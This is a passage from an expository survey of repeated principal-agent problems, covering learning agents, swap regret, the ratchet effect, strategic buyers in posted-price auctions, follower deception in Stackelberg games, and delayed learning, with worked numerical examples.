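| | Principal's average payoff | Agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of 10% | 3.6 | 0 |
| 80%, then nothing | 4.4 | 2.0 |

The agent earns 3.6 per round in the first phase and loses 2.8 per round in the second. The principal could stop paying earlier and let the agent drop to the second action, but the free work would then be worth only 4 per round, less than the principal's current average. The principal pays generously at first because it profits from the free work later, and the agent keeps part of that pay. Against an agent with no swap regret, the principal would offer 10% throughout, so this agent earns more with its cruder algorithm.

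Guruganesh and colleagues prove that, in a family of problems with n actions, moving from the best fixed contract to the best two-phase one multiplies total welfare by a factor of order n and the agent's payoff by a factor of order log n. The result still holds when the rewards change slightly.

### An uncertain end date

The principal has to know when the relationship will end. If the three-action task stops after round 600, the principal has earned no more than it would have with a fixed contract, and if the task continues past round 1,200 without pay, the agent stops working.

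At that point the principal can offer a share just above 1/3, which keeps the agent at action 2 and again earns the principal 1/3 per round. The principal stays 100 ahead of the fixed contract, but as a percentage of the fixed contract's total earnings, this lead falls from 25% at round 1,200 to 12.5% at round 2,400 and 2.5% at round 12,000.

No strategy can avoid this decline forever. To stay ahead by a given percentage at every possible end date, the principal must keep lowering the average share, which cannot fall below zero. Guruganesh and colleagues derive from this a limit on how uncertain the end date can be. In the three-action example, the principal cannot guarantee an advantage of ε if the latest possible end date is more than e^(1/(2ε)) times the earliest. This limit is about 7 times for an advantage of 25% and about 150 times for 10%. The researchers also prove that if the principal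 would have an advantage with a known end date, it can guarantee some advantage for any finite range of dates, so an uncertain end date only partly protects the agent.

### Learning agents as approximate best-responders

A learning agent reacts to the contracts it has already received, so the principal's promises about future ones have no effect on it. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2025) therefore studies a principal that cannot commit. In each round, the agent's algorithm determines how it will act before the agent knows the principal's decision, and the principal can change its strategy at any time. The model covers contracts, Stackelberg games and persuasion, in which the principal influences the agent by choosing what information to reveal.

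Suppose the principal offers the same contract in every round, and the agent's regret is δ per round. On average, the agent then earns within δ of what its best response would earn. This reduces the repeated problem to a single round with an agent that only approximately best-responds. Lin and Chen prove that the principal can get within order √δ of U*, its best payoff when it can commit and the agent best-responds exactly. When δ is small, a principal that cannot commit can therefore do nearly as well as one that can, by offering the same contract every round.

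Exploitation has a matching limit. If the agent's swap regret is δ per round, the principal can earn at most U* plus an amount of order δ. The proof relies on the fact that changing the contracts by a small amount proportional to δ can turn the agent's near-best responses into exact ones. The principal would earn at most U* with the changed contracts, so it cannot have earned much more with the original ones. This limit does not hold against mean-based agents, and Lin and Chen construct a persuasion problem in which the principal earns significantly more than U* from such an agent.

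The principal's possible loss is of order √δ, which is much larger than δ when δ is small, because an agent can keep its average loss low by making many mistakes that each cost it almost nothing. In the three-action example, suppose the principal pays a share of 2/3 + x. Taking action 2 instead of action 3 costs the agent x/2, so it can do this in a fraction 2δ/x of the rounds. Each such round costs the principal about 1/6. A larger x makes the mistakes rarer, but the principal pays it in nearly every round. The total loss is about

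x + δ/(3x),

which is smallest when x = √(δ/3), where it equals about 1.15√δ. If δ is 0.0003, the principal pays an extra 0.01, the agent still makes the mistake in 6% of rounds, and the principal loses about 0.02 per round. Reducing the agent's regret a hundredfold reduces this loss only tenfold.

The loss would be smaller if each action the agent took had to be nearly optimal, as *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* assumes. An extra share of just over 2δ would then rule out action 2, and the principal's loss would be proportional to δ. Lin and Chen show that the square root is unavoidable for learning agents in general, even if the principal adapts its strategy and the agent has no swap regret.

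Common algorithms have a total regret of order √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, δ is about 0.001, so the principal might lose about 0.03 per round compared with U* and could gain at most about 0.001 from an agent with no swap regret. The constants depend on how much better a contract can make each action for the agent than the alternatives. In the three-action example, no contract makes action 2 better than both alternatives by more than 1/12, so Lin and Chen's limit on the principal's gain becomes 12δ.

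### Choosing a learning rule

Whether an agent should use a simple rule or a sophisticated one depends partly on the kind of deal. In contracts, a simple mean-based rule can help both sides, but in auctions it can hurt the buyer. Zhao recounts earlier work showing that a seller who changes the auction over time can extract the full value of the goods from a mean-based buyer.

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) compares learning rules for an agent that knows its own payoffs but not its opponent's. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well against every possible opponent and clearly better against some. No single rule is best, but rules with no swap regret are never dominated. Multiplicative weights and similar rules are dominated in some games, though often by a rule that itself has swap regret.

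Their analysis treats each learning rule as a menu of long-run outcomes from which the opponent picks its favourite. All rules with no swap regret have the same menu, and every other no-regret rule has that menu plus further outcomes. An agent could therefore start from the no-swap-regret menu and add outcomes that it would like a principal to choose, such as the two-phase outcome that earns it 2.0 in the four-action example. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) shows that if the agent can assign probabilities to the opponents it might face, it can efficiently compute the best no-regret rule to commit to.

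The size of the agent's adjustments also affects how much an opponent can exploit it. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies this in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The learners use a family of rules that includes multiplicative weights, with a step size η that sets how strongly they react to past payoffs. A slow learner takes about 1/η rounds to abandon its bad actions, and the opponent gains in the meantime. A fast learner overreacts, so an opponent that alternates between strategies can gain an amount of order ηT over T rounds. These two gains are balanced when η is about 1/√T. For a million rounds, that is a step size of 0.001, and each gain is about 1,000 before constants. Raising the step size to 0.01 reduces the first gain to 100 but increases the second to 10,000. Contracts are not zero-sum, so these figures don't carry over directly,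 but learning agents are likely to face the same tradeoff between reacting late and overreacting.

Avoiding swap regret is harder when the agent has private information that changes each round, such as a bidder's value for each new item, or when it takes several actions in sequence. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) defines a version for these cases called profile swap regret. The definition splits the average record of play into pairs of fixed strategies, one for each side, and measures how much the agent would have gained by best-responding within each pair. A record can be split in many ways, so the definition uses the split with the smallest gain. An opponent cannot profit from manipulating a learner if and only if the learner's profile swap regret per round shrinks to zero. The paper's algorithm runs in polynomial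 time and limits an opponent's total gain from manipulation to order √(dT), where d is the dimension of the game and T is the number of rounds. Measuring the profile swap regret in a given record is NP-hard, even though the algorithm keeps it low.

Zhao found that a bidder in an auction can protect itself from the seller while still using multiplicative weights. The bidder has a fixed range of possible values for the item and always bids at least as much for a higher value. It uses the algorithm to learn what fraction of its values should go with each bid, adjusting the fractions according to how a small change in each would affect its payoff. If all bidders do this, the seller's average revenue can exceed that of the best fixed auction by only a vanishing amount. This holds even if the seller changes the format every round, as long as a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a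 bid of zero costs nothing. Any no-regret algorithm gives the same protection, so in this setting the protection comes from how the bidder represents its choices.

Protection is harder when several agents face the same principal. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, give the example of sellers on an online marketplace whose owner knows how their pricing software learns. Even if every seller's algorithm has no swap regret, the owner may gain by changing its strategy over time. The paper constructs algorithms that prevent this when all the sellers use them, without any shared source of randomness. But these algorithms have to compute a Nash equilibrium among the sellers in every round, which is believed to be intractable in general. Collina and colleagues prove that no efficient alternative exists unless Nash equilibria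 can be computed efficiently.

All of these protections limit the principal to what it could earn with a fixed strategy, which may still be a lot if the principal can discover the agent's type. Okumura (2025), in *Robust Learning with Private Information*, considers a buyer whose private value never changes. Suppose the value is either 0.2 or 0.4, and the seller charges 0.3 for a while. A buyer with the higher value learns to buy, and one with the lower value learns not to. The seller then charges just under the value it has identified. Every no-regret rule, including those with no swap regret, is vulnerable because it must respond almost optimally to a price that stays the same for long enough, and this response reveals the buyer's value.

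Okumura's remedy is an algorithm that checks whether the seller is adapting to the buyer. It first explores in a way that does not depend on the buyer's value and records the results as a baseline. It then learns as usual while testing whether later results are consistent with that baseline. If they differ in a way that suggests the seller is personalising its terms, the algorithm permanently stops buying. This threat makes personalised prices unprofitable, and in the long run each type of buyer earns at least what it would under the seller's best fixed menu. If the seller's terms come from a fixed distribution, the buyer still learns its best action at the fastest possible rate.

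The protection depends on the buyer's commitment to the algorithm. After a price change triggers the test, the buyer gives up purchases that would still be slightly profitable, so a buyer that could override its software would be tempted to make them. Okumura's model also requires the seller to know the algorithm in advance, because an unknown threat cannot deter the seller.

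## Agents that mislead a learning principal

The agents in this section are non-myopic, and they know their own costs and how the principal uses what it observes. They act to change the contract itself, whereas the high earners in the simulated tax economies only timed their income to suit the current tax schedule.

Economists first encountered the problem in planned economies, where planners used a firm's current output to help set its next target. Weitzman, in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives*, calls this practice almost universal in economic planning. Managers could expect a harder target if they beat the current one, so they held output back, which is known as the ratchet effect. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, give the example of an efficient typist who soon has too much work.

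### A refusal that pays

Suppose a task is worth 1 to the principal. The agent's cost of doing it is 0.2 with probability 0.75 and 0.6 otherwise, and never changes. In each round, the principal offers a payment and the agent accepts or refuses.

A principal that never learns does best by always offering 0.2. Only low-cost agents accept, so the principal earns 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 per round on average. A principal that learns might also offer 0.2 first, then treat a refusal as proof of a high cost and offer 0.6 from then on.

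| Principal's rule | Agents | What low-cost agents do | Principal's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always offer 0.2 | Any | Accept | 0.6 |
| Always offer 0.6 | Any | Accept | 0.4 |
| Offer 0.2, then 0.6 after a refusal | Myopic | Accept 0.2 | About 0.7 |
| Offer 0.2, then 0.6 after a refusal | Patient | Refuse once, then accept 0.6 | About 0.4 |

A low-cost agent gains nothing by accepting an offer of 0.2, but if it refuses once, it earns 0.4 in every later round. When agents are patient, the learning principal therefore does worse than one that ignores all the evidence.

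The principal could open with 0.3 so that a low-cost agent gives up more by refusing. With two rounds, the agent earns 0.1 by accepting but reveals its cost, and the principal then offers only 0.2. If it refuses, it earns nothing now and 0.4 in the next round, which is worth 0.4γ today, where γ is its discount factor. It therefore refuses whenever γ is above 1/4. The threshold is the same with infinitely many rounds if the principal keeps paying 0.3 after an acceptance.

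This principal assumes that every refusal comes from a high-cost agent. A more suspicious principal would realise that some come from low-cost agents. If all low-cost agents refused 0.3, a refusal would carry no information, and the principal would go back to offering 0.2. If none of them did, a refusal would prove that the agent's cost was high, and the principal would offer 0.6. With γ = 1, a third of low-cost agents refuse in equilibrium, and they account for half of all refusals. After a refusal, the principal expects to earn 0.4 whether it offers 0.2 or 0.6. It offers 0.6 a quarter of the time, so a low-cost agent expects to gain 0.1 from refusing, the same amount it gave up by turning down 0.3. Over the two rounds the principal earns 0.95, compared with 1.2 if it could commit to offering 0.2 both times.

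The principal can't easily make that promise, because after a refusal it would earn 0.4 by raising the offer to 0.6 and no more than that by keeping the offer unchanged. If it cannot commit, its best opening offer is 0.2 + 0.4γ, just enough to get every low-cost agent to accept. When both sides discount at the same rate, this earns the principal 0.6 + 0.4γ in total, which is 0.2γ less than the 0.6 + 0.6γ it would earn from a binding offer of 0.2 in both rounds.

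### When the principal cannot commit

Freixas and colleagues analyse a model with the same structure. A planner and a firm interact for two periods, and only the firm knows whether its productivity is high or low. The planner pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of output. To keep an unproductive firm in business, the planner has to offer terms that would leave a productive firm some profit. That profit grows as the planner becomes more convinced that productivity is low, so a productive firm would like to look unproductive.

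To pass as unproductive, a productive firm has to produce as little as an unproductive one in the first period, which costs it some profit. If this cost exceeds the most it could gain later, the firm reveals that it is productive. If the cost is less than the firm would gain even from a planner that had learned nothing, it always holds back. If the cost is between these two amounts, the firm randomises, as the low-cost agents did with the offer of 0.3.

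A higher bonus usually makes holding back more expensive. When it does, the best first-period bonus is at least as high as in a one-period relationship. Getting a firm to reveal its type for certain can still be expensive. In Freixas and colleagues' example, production costs rise with the square of output. With γ = 0.9, a firm that is twice as productive as the other type reveals itself for certain only if the bonus is 1.34 times what a fully informed planner would pay. If the firm is only 10% more productive, the multiple rises to 3.15, because a small cut in output is enough to imitate the other type. Sometimes the planner's best choice is to open with terms so poor that an unproductive firm shuts down, even though the planner would want both types to operate in a one-period relationship.

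The planner would always prefer to commit. Freixas and colleagues suggest several reasons why planners do not commit in practice: a successor may ignore the plan, long-term plans are expensive to write, and a binding plan would have to specify how the planner will respond to information it does not yet have.

With a continuous range of abilities, full revelation becomes impossible. Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, consider a regulator that sees a firm's costs but not its efficiency or effort. If every type of firm revealed itself in the first period, none would make any profit in the second. A firm could then gain by acting as though it were less efficient by a small amount d. Its first-period profit would fall only in proportion to d², because it was already maximizing that profit, while its second-period profit would rise by about d, a much larger amount.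 Every type therefore wants to pass for a slightly less efficient one, and no first-period contract can prevent this.

If the regulator can commit, it does best to offer the optimal one-period contract twice and ignore what it learned in between. Laffont and Tirole quote Katz and Kahn's observation that factory workers doubt management will keep piece rates high once output goes up.

An agent can mislead the principal without having private information at the start. In *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, Bhaskar considers a job whose difficulty neither side knows. Since the principal can't see effort, an agent that shirks makes the job look hard and gets better terms later. The principal can counter this with stronger incentives now, but these may make the agent overwork, which makes the job look easy. The agent can then quit before the principal acts on that belief.

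A principal with many agents has more reason to keep its word. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) studies a principal that contracts with many agents at once. If it exploits those who have revealed their abilities, later agents will stop revealing theirs. Because this threat restrains the principal, each agent is more willing to reveal its ability. In the best contracts, most of the reward for doing so comes early.

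### The No Learning Theorem

Commitment removes the ratchet effect, but it does not make learning profitable in the refusal example. In *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) describe a general result from pricing that they call the No Learning Theorem. A seller offers the same kind of good to the same buyer in every round. The buyer's value never changes, and the seller knows only the probability of each possible value. The buyer is as patient as the seller and knows the seller's pricing policy in advance. Under these conditions, no policy that reacts to the buyer's past choices earns more than charging the best one-round price in every round.

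The proof converts any such policy into a one-round sale. The seller asks the buyer for its value and works out how a buyer with that value would respond to the policy over all the rounds. It then picks one of those rounds at random and carries out that round's outcome. Lying to this seller has the same effect as imitating a buyer with a different value under the original policy. The buyer could have done that and chose not to, so it has no reason to lie. The one-round sale therefore earns the policy's average revenue, which cannot exceed the revenue from the best one-round price.

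A principal that pays for a task is in the same position as this seller. Paying 0.2 for a task worth 1 is equivalent to giving the agent the task's full value and charging 0.8 for it. An agent with a cost of 0.2 would pay up to 0.8, and one with a cost of 0.6 would pay up to 0.4. The theorem therefore applies exactly to the refusal example, so no policy can earn more than 0.6 per round from agents as patient as the principal. Laffont and Tirole's argument for repeating the one-period contract relies on the same conversion.

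### Buyers who are less patient than the seller

The theorem no longer applies if the buyer cares less about the future than the seller does. Amin and colleagues measure the buyer's patience by its horizon, the sum of its discount factors over all T rounds. The horizon is T for a buyer that does not discount, but only about 10 rounds for a buyer with γ = 0.9, however large T is.

Their seller does not know the distribution of the buyer's values. Strategic regret is the seller's shortfall in revenue compared with facing a truthful buyer. They prove that every pricing algorithm can have a strategic regret of at least a twelfth of the buyer's horizon. For a fully patient buyer over T rounds, this is T/12, or about 0.08 per round when values lie between 0 and 1. The proof again reduces repeated pricing to a one-round sale. A seller that posted random prices could quickly learn the buyer's values,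 because the buyer would have no reason to lie, but it could not profit from what it learned.

Amin and colleagues propose a simple algorithm for selling to a buyer whose value is fixed. The seller starts at the highest possible price, lowers it by a small percentage after each refusal, and leaves it unchanged after an acceptance, so buying never raises the price. A buyer who refuses goes without the good now and can gain only a slightly lower price later.

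In a game of a million rounds, each refusal lowers the price by about 0.1%. If the buyer's value is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the seller is guaranteed to lose no more than about 0.02 per round. With γ = 0.999, the buyer's horizon is about 1,000 rounds, and the guarantee is useless because the loss it allows exceeds the total value of the goods.

When the buyer's value changes from round to round, the seller has to estimate how often each price would sell. Amin and colleagues' second algorithm does this in increasingly long phases. In each phase, it tests every price for a set number of rounds, then charges the best one for the remaining rounds. The buyer has no reason to lie once testing ends, because its choices then don't affect later prices. During testing, the buyer can lie only by giving up a good purchase or making a bad one, and it has to do this more often to mislead a longer test. Longer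 tests therefore make the estimates more accurate and the buyer more honest, but they leave fewer rounds for charging the best price.

*Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) proves that no price-lowering algorithm can avoid a loss of order √T. It gives a different algorithm, designed to deter false refusals, whose loss is within a factor of order log T of the best possible. Such improvements cannot help against a fully patient buyer. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020), a survey, concludes that a seller can extract the surplus when the buyer is much more impatient than the seller.

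### Passing for another type

An agent can imitate one with a different cost by refusing a fair offer. The same trick works more generally in Stackelberg games where a leader learns the follower's payoffs from its responses. More observations do not help the leader, because a follower that consistently acts on false payoffs behaves exactly like one that really has them.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) considers a follower that imitates one of the types the leader already thinks possible. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) lets the follower fake any payoffs. The follower can always compute the most profitable false payoffs in polynomial time. It can also choose false payoffs that leave the leader with only one best strategy, so the outcome does not depend on how the leader breaks ties. Doing so reduces the follower's true payoff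 by an arbitrarily small amount.

How much an agent gains from deception depends on which lies the principal will believe. In the refusal example, a low-cost agent that imitates the high-cost type gains 0.4 per round. If the principal would believe any cost, the agent could feign a cost of 0.99 and keep 0.79 of the total surplus of 0.8, much as in Deng and Li's result. A principal that knows which types are plausible limits its losses. One that expects deception can do better still by choosing a policy under which the agent gains nothing by deceiving it, which in this example means offering 0.2 whatever the agent does.

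An agent can also deceive the principal by performing better than usual. Dahleh, Horel and Niazi (2024), in *Mitigating Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Contracts with Non-Myopic Agents*, describe an insurer that monitors a driver for a period and then sets the premium. The driver may drive unusually carefully while monitored and go back to normal afterwards. The insurer commits in advance to a rule that links the later reward to the earlier driving. If drivers' types vary continuously, the only rule that gets them to drive naturally during monitoring is one that pays everybody the same, which makes the monitoring pointless.

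If drivers fall into separate types, the reward can rise in small steps. Suppose a driver who takes care a is paid u per unit and bears a cost of θa²/2. With u = 1 during monitoring, a driver with θ = 1 chooses a = 1, while one with θ = 2 chooses a = 0.5 and would lose 0.25 by imitating the first. If the less careful driver will receive 1 per unit after monitoring, the insurer can offer the more careful one up to 1.41 before imitation becomes worthwhile. If the less careful driver has θ = 1.1, the limit falls to 1.005. As in Laffont and Tirole's model, an agent loses almost nothing by telling a small lie, so the principal can hardly reward small differences. Dahleh and colleagues show that the insurer can use more varied rewards if it also observes the later driving and penalises drivers whose behaviour changes.

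### Two results that seem to conflict

These examples do not show how often a principal can profit from learning about a patient agent. Two recent papers on general games appear to give opposite answers.

In *Is Knowledge Power?*, Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) study two equally patient players. One knows the game exactly, and the other receives a signal that reveals it only some of the time. Each chooses a learning algorithm, and the two algorithms must form an equilibrium, meaning neither player could earn more by switching. The benchmark is a player's Stackelberg value, which is what it would earn as a leader who knew the game.

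The informed player can always reach this benchmark in some equilibrium, where it plays its best leader strategy in every round and the other player uses an algorithm with no swap regret. But for any level of signal accuracy short of perfect, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues construct a pair of games in which no equilibrium gives the uninformed player its average Stackelberg value.

The two games look the same to the uninformed player because its own payoffs are the same in both. To reach its Stackelberg value, it would have to steer play to one outcome in the first game and to another in the second. But the informed player prefers the first outcome in both games, so it always acts as though the first game were the real one. Low-cost agents do the same when they refuse an offer of 0.2.

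An initially uninformed player may be unable to reach its Stackelberg value even after it learns which game it is playing. This happens in an equilibrium of a variation on these games, because the informed player would have behaved differently if its opponent had been going to use the information. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues connect this with research on follower deception, including *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023), in which the better-informed player also profits by shaping what the other believes.

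Albert and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion. In their model, the leader knows the probability of each follower type and announces in advance how it will respond to anything the follower might do. The follower is fully strategic and as patient as the leader. They call learning effective if the leader treats followers differently according to their past behaviour and earns more than it would by repeating its best fixed strategy.

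They prove that learning is effective in a long enough game if some group of types meets two conditions. Under the best fixed strategy, the group's best responses must not overlap with those of the other types, and the leader must prefer a different strategy when facing that group alone. The leader then plays the fixed strategy in every round but the last, when it switches to the strategy designed for the group if the follower has behaved like a member throughout. With enough rounds, an outsider never gains by imitating the group, because it would have to choose a worse action in every earlier round to influence only the last one.

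Pricing fails the first condition because, at the best fixed price, some type of buyer is indifferent between buying and refusing. That buyer loses nothing by imitating the types that refuse. In the refusal example, the low-cost agent is in this position when offered 0.2.

In games with random payoffs, the conditions usually hold. They fail with probability at most of order 1/K, where K is the number of follower types, provided that no follower action tends to be better than the rest and no leader action is always best. Albert and colleagues also checked random games with five leader actions, using 100 games for each combination in the table.

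| Follower actions | Games meeting the conditions, two types | Games meeting the conditions, five types |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 71% |
| 10 | 56% | 94% |
| 15 | 73% | 98% |

These percentages are lower bounds on how often learning helps, because learning can also help when the conditions don't hold. In a separate set of random games with two follower types and payoffs between 0 and 1, the leader's average payoff rose moderately, from 0.90 in a single round to 0.95 per round over three rounds. Part of that increase comes from being able to commit to rewards and punishments, which would help even a leader that knew the follower's type.

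It is easy to design a learning rule that a patient follower can exploit, and one of the paper's own examples is such a rule. The leader earns 1 when its action matches the follower's and 0 otherwise. One type of follower always prefers action 0 in a single round and the other always prefers action 1, but each earns 1 when the leader plays the opposite of its preferred action and only 0.5 when the leader matches it. The proposed leader starts with action 0 and switches permanently to action 1 if the follower ever plays 1. A follower that prefers 0 could therefore play 1 once, losing 0.5, and then gain 0.5 in every later round, which leaves it better off if there are three or more rounds. Albert and colleagues state instead that each type does best by always playing its preferred action.

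Their conclusion still holds if the leader instead copies the follower's previous action. Each time a follower pretends, it then loses 0.5 and gains 0.5 only once, so followers gain nothing overall by pretending. If they break ties in the leader's favour, the leader earns 1 in almost every round. A leader that asked followers for their type and then played a fixed strategy would earn 0.5.

### How both can be true

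The two papers differ in what they assume and in what they count as success.

| | Ananthakrishnan and colleagues | Albert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Neither player moves first; each algorithm must be a best response to the other | The leader announces a binding policy |
| Benchmark | The payoff of a leader who knows the game | The best fixed strategy for a leader who knows only the probabilities |
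| Games | Constructed to be difficult | Drawn at random |
| Result | The benchmark is sometimes out of reach | Learning usually beats the benchmark |

The difference in benchmarks alone would allow both results to hold in the same game. In the refusal example, a principal that knew each agent's cost would earn 0.7 per round, and the best fixed offer earns 0.6. A policy that earned 0.65 would fall short of the first benchmark but exceed the second. The No Learning Theorem rules out such a policy in this example, but not in every game.

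Commitment matters because the leader in Albert and colleagues' proof must not use what it learns until the last round. Without commitment, the leader would use the information immediately, and followers who expected this would hide their type, which is the ratchet effect again.

Prior beliefs also matter. Both papers assume that the players know how likely each game or type is. Albert and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Balseiro, Kim and Russo (2021), who study a principal that does not trust any one set of probabilities and judges each policy by its worst case. Under two assumptions that Albert and colleagues' games also satisfy, such a principal can do no better than a fixed mechanism, because a policy that gains on average across types may gain nothing in the worst case.

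### What this means for contracts

Random games are a poor model of most contracts. When payoffs are random, different types of follower want different things from the leader, which can often provide them without lowering its own payoff. In a contract, every type of agent wants more money, which the principal has to pay. Albert and colleagues note that their result would fail completely if the random process generated only pricing games. When agents differ only in the cost of a single task and the principal can choose any payment, the principal gains nothing from learning if the agent is patient.

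Learning becomes more useful when the principal cannot set payments freely. In one of Albert and colleagues' examples, a buyer values a good at 8, 35 or 96 with equal probability. A seller that can charge any price does best by always charging 96, which earns 32 per round. If it can charge only 22, 40 or 61, its best fixed strategy is to mix 22 and 61 so that the price averages 35, which earns about 23.3. Over two rounds, it can do better by charging 61 first and switching to the mix only if the buyer refuses. A buyer with a value of 96 still accepts at once, because buying twice at 61 gains it 70, while waiting for the lower average price gains it only 61. The seller then earns about 26.2 per round. An employer with a rigid pay scale might gain from learning in the same way, but it would earn more if it could set the right pay from the start.

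Contracts with several actions fall between pricing and random games. The best contract usually leaves some type of agent indifferent between two actions, so that type can imitate another at little loss. Other types may still respond in clearly different ways, so one has to check Albert and colleagues' conditions case by case.

Information that the agent cannot influence is more valuable to the principal than the agent's behaviour. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that if the uninformed player receives outside signals that become accurate over time, that player gets its full Stackelberg value in some equilibrium. In the refusal example, a reliable audit of costs would let the principal pay each agent exactly its cost, which would raise the principal's average payoff from 0.6 to 0.7.

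The principal needs to know how common each type is even to choose the best fixed offer. Offering 0.2 is better than offering 0.6 only if more than half of all agents have the lower cost. One-time agents, like those in Zhu and colleagues' model, have no reason to mislead the principal, so it can learn this proportion from them and then offer long-term agents a fixed contract based on the result. If it has to learn from a long-term agent instead, the agent must be less patient than the principal, and the principal must limit how much the agent can gain from each lie, for example by reacting only after a delay.

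## Learning slowly to remove the gain from manipulation

A principal can make deception unprofitable by reacting late, as long as the agent cares less about the future than the principal does. The agents here know their own costs and plan ahead, but they discount each later round by a factor γ below 1, while the principal values all rounds equally.

Haghtalab and colleagues developed this idea into a general method for Stackelberg games. The principal waits D rounds before using what it observes, so each round's contract depends only on what happened at least D rounds earlier.

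Suppose the agent's payoff in each round lies between 0 and 1. What it does today can change its contracts only from D rounds ahead, and the most it can gain is one unit in every round from then on. Today, that is worth

γ^D + γ^(D+1) + γ^(D+2) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ).

Suppose an action would give the agent a payoff today that is more than ε = γ^D/(1 − γ) below that of its best response. The agent does better to best-respond today and keep the rest of its plan, because the contracts before round D are the same either way and the later ones cannot make up the loss. The agent therefore always takes an ε-approximate best response.

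The table shows the delay that limits the gain from manipulation to a given level. The agent's horizon is 1/(1 − γ), the total weight it puts on all rounds.

| γ | Horizon | Delay for a gain of at most 0.01 | Delay for a gain of at most 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 66 | 88 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 917 | 1,146 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11,508 | 13,809 |

Reducing the gain tenfold adds relatively little to the delay, but a tenfold longer horizon makes the delay more than ten times as long.

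### The refusal example with a delay

In the refusal example, the task costs an agent either 0.2 or 0.6. Suppose the principal offers 0.3 in the first round and 0.2 in rounds 2 through D. After round D, it offers 0.6 to an agent that refused the first offer and 0.2 to one that accepted. A low-cost agent loses 0.1 by refusing, and its later gain, discounted to the first round, is 0.4γ^D/(1 − γ). The table shows the shortest delay that makes refusal unprofitable and the principal's earnings over 10,000 rounds with that delay.

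| γ | Delay | Principal's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 36 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 597 | 0.69 |
| 0.999 | 8,290 | 0.62 |

The best fixed offer earns 0.60, and a principal that knew every agent's cost would earn 0.70. By delaying, the principal therefore gets almost the full value of learning when the agent is impatient, but little of it when the agent is patient. If the agent does not discount at all, the No Learning Theorem rules out any gain.

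This works only if the principal commits to the delay. After the agent refuses in the first round, the principal knows that the agent has a high cost, but it must keep offering 0.2 until the delay is over.

### Copies and batches

The principal can run any learning algorithm with a delay of D rounds by starting D separate copies and using them in turn, so each copy acts once every D rounds. This is wasteful because every copy has to learn the same thing from scratch. If one copy has a regret of √T over T rounds, D copies together have a regret of √(DT). With a million rounds and a delay of 917, the regret per round rises from 0.001 to about 0.03.

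Batching usually wastes less. The principal groups rounds into batches and updates its plan only between them. Within a batch, it can test several contracts, or test one and use its best contract so far for the remaining rounds. An agent's response late in one batch could still affect the next almost immediately, so batching alone does not guarantee the full delay. Haghtalab and colleagues fix this by running two copies of the algorithm on alternate batches, which at most doubles the regret.

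### Small errors and large ones

Even with delay, the agent's responses are not exact, so the learning algorithm also has to tolerate errors of up to ε in the agent's payoff. The harm these errors cause depends on the problem.

Sometimes an agent's near-best response changes the principal's payoff only slightly, whatever the principal does. A buyer whose decision is within ε of the best acts as if its value for the good were off by at most ε. If demand changes smoothly with price, the seller's average revenue changes by an amount proportional to ε. The seller can allow for this by slightly widening its confidence intervals.

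In other problems, the agent responds correctly except near a boundary between two actions, where an error can cost the principal a lot. In the three-action example, with an ε of 0.01, the agent may take either action 2 or action 3 at any payment between 2.97 and 3.03, and the choice changes the principal's payoff by about 1. Averaging more observations does not help, because the agent could give the wrong response every time. The principal has to locate the boundary without relying on responses close to it, then pay a little more than 3.03, which costs it about 0.025 per round.

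Haghtalab and colleagues' main application has errors of this second kind. A defender divides its protection among n targets, and an attacker chooses one to attack. They show that the best defence also leaves the attacker with the lowest possible payoff. If the attacker chooses a target optimally, the defender can therefore infer that the best defence protects that target at least as much as the current one does. If the attacker's choice is only nearly optimal, the defender uses a slightly smaller lower bound on that target's protection.

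A defender with one unit of protection to divide among n targets can start with a minimum of zero for each. It divides the remaining protection equally, waits for an attack, and raises the attacked target's minimum to that target's current level of protection. Each attack settles 1/n of the remaining protection, so with ten targets, 60 attacks settle all but about 0.2% of the original unit. The regret of the full method is of order n(log T + 1/(1 − γ)), omitting smaller logarithmic factors.

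### Pricing

A seller facing a buyer with a fixed value can use a cautious form of binary search. The seller keeps a range that must contain the value and posts the midpoint as a price once. It then charges a safe price just below the range for a batch of rounds before using the buyer's answer to the midpoint price. Since that answer may be off by ε, the seller discards a quarter of the range each time instead of half.

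Later tests need longer batches because they must be more accurate, but the safe price is by then close to the buyer's value, so the seller loses little revenue by waiting. The total regret is of order log T + H log H, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is the horizon. For a million rounds and γ = 0.99, that is about 475, or less than 0.001 per round, ignoring constant factors. No algorithm can achieve regret of lower order than log log T + H, so the method is close to the best possible when the buyer is patient.

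If the buyer's value varies from round to round, the seller picks about T^(1/4) evenly spaced prices, or 32 for a million rounds, and charges them in turn. It drops a price once the data, excluding the last D rounds, show that another price is better. Because of this delay, the seller keeps charging bad prices after it could have dropped them. If m prices remain, each gets about D/m of these extra rounds, so the delay costs the seller at most about D(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/32), or 4D, in total.

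The overall regret is of order √T + H, up to logarithmic factors. This result requires demand to be smooth and revenue to fall on both sides of a single best price. A contract problem with a few distinct actions does not meet these conditions, because the principal's payoff jumps.

### Finite Stackelberg games

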